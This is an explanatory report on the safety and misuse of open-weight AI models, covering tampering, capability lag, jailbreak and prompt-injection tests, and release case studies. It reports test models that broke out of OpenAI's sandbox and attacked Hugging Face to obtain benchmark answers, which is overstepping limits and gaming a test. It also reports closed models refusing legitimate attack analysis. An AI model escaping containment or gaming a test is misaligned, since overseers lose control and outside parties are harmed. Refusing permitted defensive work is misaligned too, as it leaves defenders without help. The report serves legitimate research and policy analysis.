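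Hacking depends on facts too, but much of the skill is ordinary programming. Someone who repairs a flaw in a program has to understand how it could be exploited, and a manual on network security is useful to both attackers and defenders. A developer who filtered all of this material out of the training data would probably end up with a model that was worse at both programming and defense. If the developer removed only the texts that describe attacks, a capable model might still work out many of them from what it knew about software.

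The gpt-oss study offers some indirect support for this. Most of the model's failures on hacking tasks came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, giving up too early on promising approaches and struggling with its tools. Better general training could correct these without any texts about hacking. Casper and colleagues still regard filtering for cybersecurity as an open question because no one has properly tested the argument. Filters don't perfectly separate dangerous from harmless text in biology either. The stricter filter in "Deep Ignorance" removed 8.4 per cent of the documents used in the main part of training, many of them harmless.

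### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web while working on specialist problems. They trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a computer system to find hidden text.

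They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, whose refusals they had removed for the biology tests. They also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The main question was whether gpt-oss could reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

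| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused | Small gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
| Compared with open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
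| Clear weakness | Finding errors in laboratory procedures, where experts did better | No success in realistic simulated networks without hints |

On the outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add only a small amount of risk.

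The study is more informative than a test of the released model alone, which would mostly have measured its refusals. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and a determined attacker might have done better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not train the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

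They also did not modify the rival open models, which therefore look weaker than an attacker could make them. This probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the risk, so it does not undermine their main conclusion. But without those modifications, the study cannot show how dangerous the best open models already were.

A more serious objection is that the baseline rises as stronger models are released. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, but a developer could now use K2's much stronger successor, Kimi K3, as the baseline and truthfully report a small marginal risk for a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem themselves and advised developers to consider total risk as well.

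### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

OpenAI's tests measured what a model could do, but a high score does not guarantee that people can use the model's help. An uplift study directly measures how much access to AI improves people's performance on a task relevant to harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

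The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus used in gene therapy that is not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

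Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time.

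Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and the AI group was about six days faster. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success in the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 out of 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, that range would mean between about 45 and 155 successes with AI.

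The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing these errors. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. These findings are good evidence that a model's success on written biology tests can overstate how useful it is to a beginner.

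The trial is weaker evidence about the overall danger. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they split the work into separate tasks. But a real attacker might have scientific training, helpers or more than eight weeks. The trial did not cover models fine-tuned for biology, or AI agents that plan the work and check the results.

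The models in the trial were closed, but they had no classifiers, so using them was somewhat like using an equally capable open model with its safeguards removed. If open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, the range that Casper and colleagues cite, the best open models had probably caught up with those in the trial by the summer of 2026. The result is therefore most useful as a rough guide to what open models of about that time can do for a novice, and it may already understate what newer ones can do.

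### What remains untested

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems on training data, tamper-resistant training, tests under tampering, staged release, and ways to trace models after release. Many come from a lack of testing. Most experiments on tamper resistance use fine-tuning, but people can also change a model by merging it with another, removing some of its weights, or storing the weights less precisely. Researchers have shown that such changes can weaken safeguards, but have not yet used them in deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Thousands of modified models are also online, and nobody has a practical way to test them all.

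It is also unclear how much resistance would be enough. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that lasts ten times as long would raise that to hundreds of dollars, which would hardly deter anyone planning a serious crime. If the main obstacle is getting suitable data, researchers need to measure how hard that is, and they have not done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the effectiveness of these safeguards against real attackers as a key gap in the evidence.

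Some problems concern alternatives to publishing all the weights at once. A developer could give users most of a model and keep a few layers on its own computers to watch how people use the model before a full release. But users might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers do not know how the difficulty depends on the model's size or the share that stays hidden. Constantly exchanging data with the developer's computers also slows the model. Another idea is to release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion.

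The remaining problems involve tracking what happens to a model after its release. A developer can add a hidden mark to a model's output, but users can switch off the program that adds it. A mark in the weights is harder to remove, but it must survive later changes to the model and not make the model worse. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to determine whether one descends from the other, and have used this method to reconstruct family trees of open models.

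## How open models are used and misused after release

Experiments can show what people could do with an open-weight model, but it is harder to find out what they have done with one, because developers cannot see how people use downloaded copies. The evidence about open models' capabilities is good, since anyone can test them. The evidence about their use in research is fairly good, since researchers publish their results, but the evidence about their use in crime is poor.

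### Research on open and fully open models

Much of what researchers know about safeguards comes from open weights. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of 21 models to measure how easily tampering defeats refusals. A company's own service is sometimes enough. Betley, Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, a closed model that outsiders can fine-tune through OpenAI, but that service does not let them look inside the model for the cause. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses open weights for some of its research on model transparency, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

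It is uncertain how much safety research depends on open weights. In the 2026 classification of conference papers, 28 per cent of the safety papers were on interpretability, which usually requires access to a model's internal activity. The share that used open models could be lower, because researchers at a closed company can study its private models, or higher, because many papers on robustness or alignment training use open ones. The list of safety work from 2025 has far more outputs on sparse coding, which also requires internal access, than on making open-weight models less harmful. Safety researchers seem to benefit from open weights much more often than they work on the risks of releasing them.

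A researcher who has only a model's weights can study what the model does but often has to guess where it learned to do it. Fully open models remove some of this guesswork. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with a tool that searches its training text for passages that match an answer word for word. If a triage model built on OLMo applied a strange rule about chest pain, a researcher could check whether the rule appeared in that text. A match would not prove that the passage caused the answer.

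Pythia is a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI also published the weights from many points during training, so researchers can find out when a model memorised a passage or gained an ability, and whether larger models do so sooner.

Researchers with access to the data and training code can also run controlled experiments. O'Brien and colleagues could attribute their models' lack of knowledge about hazardous biology to data filtering because they had trained another model on the unfiltered text. People who download gpt-oss cannot make that comparison because OpenAI did not publish the training data. Google's researchers could test VaultGemma for memorised text because they had the original passages. An outsider could get the same output from the weights but would not have those passages to check it against.

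For a September 2026 report, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases. None came with the information about training data that the Open Source AI Definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. Researchers who need the training data therefore have to use other models, which are mostly less capable, and their results may not hold for the strongest models.

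### How far open models trail closed ones

Capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Epoch combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, so it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

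The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random selections of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, which is a generous test. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Their margins of error overlap so much that Kimi K2.6 may still count as level with Gemini 3 Pro. If the open model had to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

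The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

In July 2026, AISI reported that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave two Chinese open models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months before it.

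AISI also ran the models in simulated company networks. One requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as a different closed model released seven months before it, which was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. The upper figure of seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 in this test but is too low for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

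AISI regards the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it cannot break into the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results do not show which. No staff were trying to stop the attack, so the networks were easier to break into than a well-defended company's network would be.

### Why the estimates differ

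The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best closed models in overall capability. That is twice the average gap Epoch AI found for the same spring. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI uses whichever open model is best on each day, while CAISI assessed one model, and probably also because of the choice of tests.

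Developers can tune a model until it does well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks this is a plausible reason why open models tend to do worse on private tests, and warns that its own estimate of their lag may be too low. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on the public science questions of GPQA, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test that involves rewriting programs in other programming languages, it scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test.

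Besides tuning, another possible explanation is that strong models now answer nearly every GPQA question correctly, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between them, while the programming test still can. CAISI and AISI also both found GLM-5.2 similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, a model four months older. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long a task takes a human. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is weak because developers who copy published methods or train on a rival's outputs may find it easier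 to follow than to lead. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag also grew, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

On some tasks, open models may not lag behind closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several newly built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a model that is good at finding flaws may be much worse at exploiting them. The same DeepSeek model failed every time at a harder task set by Anthropic, which was to take full control of what a program does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class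 hacking abilities* gives success rates of 4 per cent for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 and 6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

A single release can also change the measured gap between open and closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21 per cent of the available points and Claude Mythos Preview 57 per cent. Later, in Anthropic's own runs, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used a broader index of hacking tests and found GLM-5.3 further behind than GLM-5.2 had been on AISI's short tasks. Closed models had made one of their largest jumps in April 2026, and AISI had warned that open models might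 not match it on the same schedule.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models of early 2026, on many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
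| Barry | GLM-5.3, on an index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Casper and Mindermann | Leading open models in general | 3 to 12 months |

The wide range from Casper and Mindermann covers all of these estimates, which is reasonable for a document about AI in general. But a defender who wants to know how soon criminals will have a particular skill needs an estimate for that skill.

All the estimates compare open models with closed ones that testers can access. Companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves, so the lag may be longer if unreleased models are counted. The lag is also longer for models that run on ordinary equipment. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server was about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run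 on consumer hardware match the best closed models within a year.

### What defenders can do in the meantime

Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before everyone can download a model of similar ability. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview for this reason, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Finding flaws early is useful, but somebody still has to write and test each repair, send it out, and get users to install it.

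Repairs can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can find a flaw by comparing the code before and after its repair, and the repaired code may appear before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Software companies may therefore gain more by sending out repairs faster than by finding more flaws.

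Organisations differ in how quickly they can respond. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. It may have no early access to a closed model and may depend on suppliers to repair its equipment. Six months may be enough time for a browser company but far too little for a hospital with old scanners. In biology, a lag of a few months gives defenders little help because a vaccine can take years.

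Comparing models by skill alone can also overstate how much time defenders have, because open models are often cheaper to run. A long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. More attempts won't help with a step the model can never complete, but a larger budget can help considerably. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take experts 3.1 hours. When the testers gave it more compute for the tasks it had failed, the figure rose to 10.5 hours.

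Developers of open models can gain a little time by delaying release. Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Outside testers can also start before the weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) about a week before the announced release date for that model's weights.

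### How released models respond to dangerous requests

In 2026, SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

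GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI set, but it does refuse some requests. CAISI downloaded the weights and gave the model 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack but had no openly malicious purpose. The model seems to respond less to the work itself than to a stated intention, which a criminal has no reason to include.

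Strict refusals can also hinder legitimate security work, because a specialist may need to build an attack to prove that a flaw is serious. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 after closed models had blocked their investigation of the break-in.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hidden instructions planted by outsiders. For example, an AI agent that reads a hospital's email might find a message with hidden instructions to send patient records to a stranger. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, and none worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted new attacks better than other open models did, though not as well as the closed American ones. A model can therefore resist these attacks fairly well and still do little to stop its own user from harming others.

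Fasano and colleagues, who tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, and has an interest in this result, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused requests but complied when AISI repeated them a few times.

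GLM-5.3 originally refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware. After Anthropic's researchers altered its weights to remove refusals, it refused only 6 per cent of such requests. The rate after alteration is the better guide to what a determined person could do with the model, while the original rate would have made it look about as safe as a closed one.

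Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those companies can fix these weaknesses, but people who run open models have to add their own filters. One example is Shieldstral, a small model from Mistral that checks text and images against written rules. Such a filter may help a hospital restrict what its chatbot says, but a criminal running an open model would leave it out.

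### Downloads and altered versions

Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so people adopt new models quickly. But some of the ten were about 400 times larger than others, and counting all open models together would mix simple tools with systems that might be dangerous.

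Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A company may download the same file each time it starts a new server, while someone who copies a model from a friend's drive isn't counted. Traffic is a better measure where it is available. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those. Yet closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. The two figures are from different years, but they suggest that revenue understates the use of open models, which cost much less. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from people who use AI through a company's own app.

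Versions of open models with the refusals removed are common on Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware reports that people make them mainly for simulated attacks, in which specialists test a company's defences, but criminals can use them too. Counting these versions would give only a rough idea of the danger, because one good version may matter more than many poor ones, and even a version that few people download could do great harm.

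Size is a practical obstacle to misuse, at least for now. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on 64 or more specialised chips. But a criminal could rent the chips or choose a smaller model. GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, built attacks that combined several known flaws for about $20 in usage fees.

### Recorded misuse

Fake sexual images of real people are the best-documented misuse of open models, partly because the harm is easier to notice than most. The images circulate, victims report them, and models adapted to depict particular victims often appear on public websites.

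Even here, the numbers are hard to interpret, because people can rarely tell from an image which model made it, and closed services can produce such images too. Kapoor and colleagues counted one automated service's 100,000 images as part of the risk that existed without open models, so that figure does not measure how much open models have added.

There is less evidence of other misuse of open models. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The case shows how little a licence can restrict use once people have the weights. It is debatable, though, whether a country's military research is misuse in the same sense as crime. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models.

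Misuse of closed models is documented in more detail. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group of hackers had used Claude for large-scale espionage. The group broke complicated attacks into smaller tasks and had Claude carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic could describe the method and estimate Claude's share because the requests had passed through its computers. It learned the same way about the people who had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons.

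Comparing the number of reported cases for open and closed models is misleading, because closed providers see more of the misuse of their models. A case becomes public only if somebody notices it, identifies the model and publishes the result. As an invented example, suppose criminals misuse closed and open models 1,000 times each in a year. Closed providers notice 20 per cent of their cases and publish one in ten of those, which makes 20 public reports. Victims or the police notice 4 per cent of the open-model cases, investigators can identify the model in one in ten of those, and half of the results are published, which makes two. Closed models would seem ten times as dangerous, although criminals had misused both equally often. The same problem would arise with any figures in which closed providers see more.

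How likely the misuse of an open model is to be recorded depends on the crime. A fake image is visible whatever model made it, so an open model's role has a fair chance of being discovered. After a computer break-in, investigators may find the attacker's program but be unable to tell whether a model helped write it, or which one. Planning for a biological attack might leave no public trace until the attack. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weakest as evidence of safety for the kinds of misuse that would do the most harm.

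Closed providers' reports of misuse can be biased, because a company may leave out cases that would embarrass it or publicise cases that support the rules it wants. Outsiders usually cannot check these reports or see how many cases the company missed. A provider with more users will tend to have more misuse, so a fair comparison with open models would require the number of cases per user or per request, but nobody knows how many users or requests downloaded models have.

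Companies that host open models could supply some of the missing evidence about misuse by reporting it as closed providers do, with the number of requests as well as the number of cases. Evidence about people who run a model on their own machines has to come from victims, seized computers and security firms that examine attacks afterwards.

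## Four cases of release and response

Nobody can reliably count the misuse of downloaded models, so arguments about openness rely heavily on particular cases. A case can show what people knew, what they decided and what happened next, but not what would have happened if they had decided otherwise.

### GPT-2: a release in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only its smallest version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It had little direct evidence for this. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, admitted five years later in his newsletter *Import AI* that the company had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had no experiment to support its claim about impersonation.

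Many language researchers disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the academic reaction as largely negative. Critics thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was looking for publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months and used the time between them for research. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four sizes, on a scale up to 10:

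| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. The increase from the May version was 0.84 points. This is an early example of the baseline problem, because OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had released itself three months earlier.

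Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacism, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. But when OpenAI published the full weights in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the weights.

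Supporters of the staged release can treat that lack of misuse as a sign that caution worked, while critics can treat it as proof that there was never any danger. Both views depend on what would have happened without the staged release, which the case cannot show.

Supporters of the delay have to assume that it prevented something. But by August 2019, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by the time the full version came out, other developers had published larger models. Some developers did follow OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, for instance, built a chatbot on GPT-2 and decided not to release the large version. Clark suspects that the delay nevertheless led to more copies overall, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

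The critics have to assume that somebody would have noticed any misuse. OpenAI monitored public forums, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), but a state intelligence service would be unlikely to discuss its plans there. GPT-2's text was also difficult to recognise. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output. If it was equally accurate on human writing, and GPT-2 had written 10,000 of a million online posts, the detector would have caught 9,500 of them and wrongly flagged 49,500 genuine posts. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

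A third explanation is that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. Clark writes that every misuse OpenAI predicted eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. Misuse became common once anyone could use the technology through a simple web page. He thinks the most disruptive use so far has been low-grade content written to make money, which OpenAI had not predicted.

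This is the most convincing of the three explanations because it also fits what happened afterwards. If it is right, the GPT-2 case shows that experts can predict the kind of misuse but be wrong about its timing and scale. The case is very weak evidence that releasing a model with dangerous abilities would be safe.

The case also shows how quickly the benefit of withholding a model can disappear. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and puts the figure for 2024 at roughly $250. The benefit can also disappear much sooner. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that proper research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

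In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API instead of repeating the experiment, partly to earn money and partly so that it could change the terms if people found harmful uses. Providing access this way later let OpenAI and Microsoft find and stop government-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such hackers could have used GPT-2 without OpenAI finding out.

Developers who withhold a model today can sometimes offer better evidence of its dangers than was available for GPT-2 in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares GPT-2 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations for defensive work. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. These were Anthropic's own figures, but outsiders could check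 some of the flaws it had found in public software, whereas they had nothing comparable to check for GPT-2.

### Hugging Face: defenders locked out by safeguards

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. To measure their full ability, it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that protect its products. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine connected to the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

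Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers the other half of the attack. A malicious dataset caused the company's servers to run the attackers' code. The agents then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security warnings, flagged the attack.

The staff now had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and wanted AI to help analyze it. They first tried closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The work involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the models refused much of it because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. With its help they worked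 out the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attackers' data, or the credentials in it, left the company.

This is good evidence, from a real emergency, that defenders sometimes need a model nobody else can restrict. The problem was not unique to Hugging Face. Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attacks.

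The case is weaker as evidence that open models are better at this work. Nobody gave the same records to a closed model with its safeguards relaxed, so the case shows only that GLM-5.2 was available and good enough. Some accounts also exaggerate GLM-5.2's role. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that the company used it to detect the attack, but Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the later analysis and does not name the model that detected the attack.

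Closed developers can partly remedy this by relaxing safeguards for defenders they have checked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users after the attack. Anthropic's similar programme, announced earlier in the year, has a "Defense Access" tier that covers incident response and malware analysis. With such access, Hugging Face might have been able to use Claude, but it would still have had to send sensitive records to another company during the break-in.

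Both solutions take preparation. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. That is easier for a company with its own specialised chips than for a hospital. One reader of the disclosure asked whether an organisation without such chips could do anything useful with a much smaller model.

People drew different lessons from the episode. Hugging Face wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that closed models are dangerous to rely on during an attack. David Sacks, whom Forlini describes as the Trump administration's former AI czar, went further and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. But a safeguard that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers blocks both,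 so removing it would help attackers too. Verifying users' identities addresses the problem more directly.

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whether the attackers had used an open model or a jailbroken closed one. The attackers turned out to be a closed developer's own models, running inside its own tests. The case therefore supports neither the claim that open weights arm attackers nor the idea that keeping weights secret contains dangerous abilities.

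It also casts some doubt on how well developers monitor their own systems. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company identified the attack on its internal server only on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the models had taken. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had contained the attack by that time. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype.

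### Kimi K3: responses in Washington and Beijing

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on the day of Hugging Face's disclosure and planned to publish the weights later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as GPT-2. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. It was the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China. But Moonshot said that Kimi K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it beat them at some tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch, CBS News reported.

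Neither result is evidence of how dangerous the model is, because a model that is excellent at building websites can still be mediocre at biology. Even so, the launch made it harder for governments to treat the release of near-frontier weights as a future problem.

The next day President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but in the same speech he warned about the way AI was advancing. Chinese guidance is also mixed. Tse and colleagues cite a framework from the national standards committee on cybersecurity, TC260, that calls for stronger safety measures around open models. It asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses, though such prohibitions are as hard to enforce as Meta's licence was.

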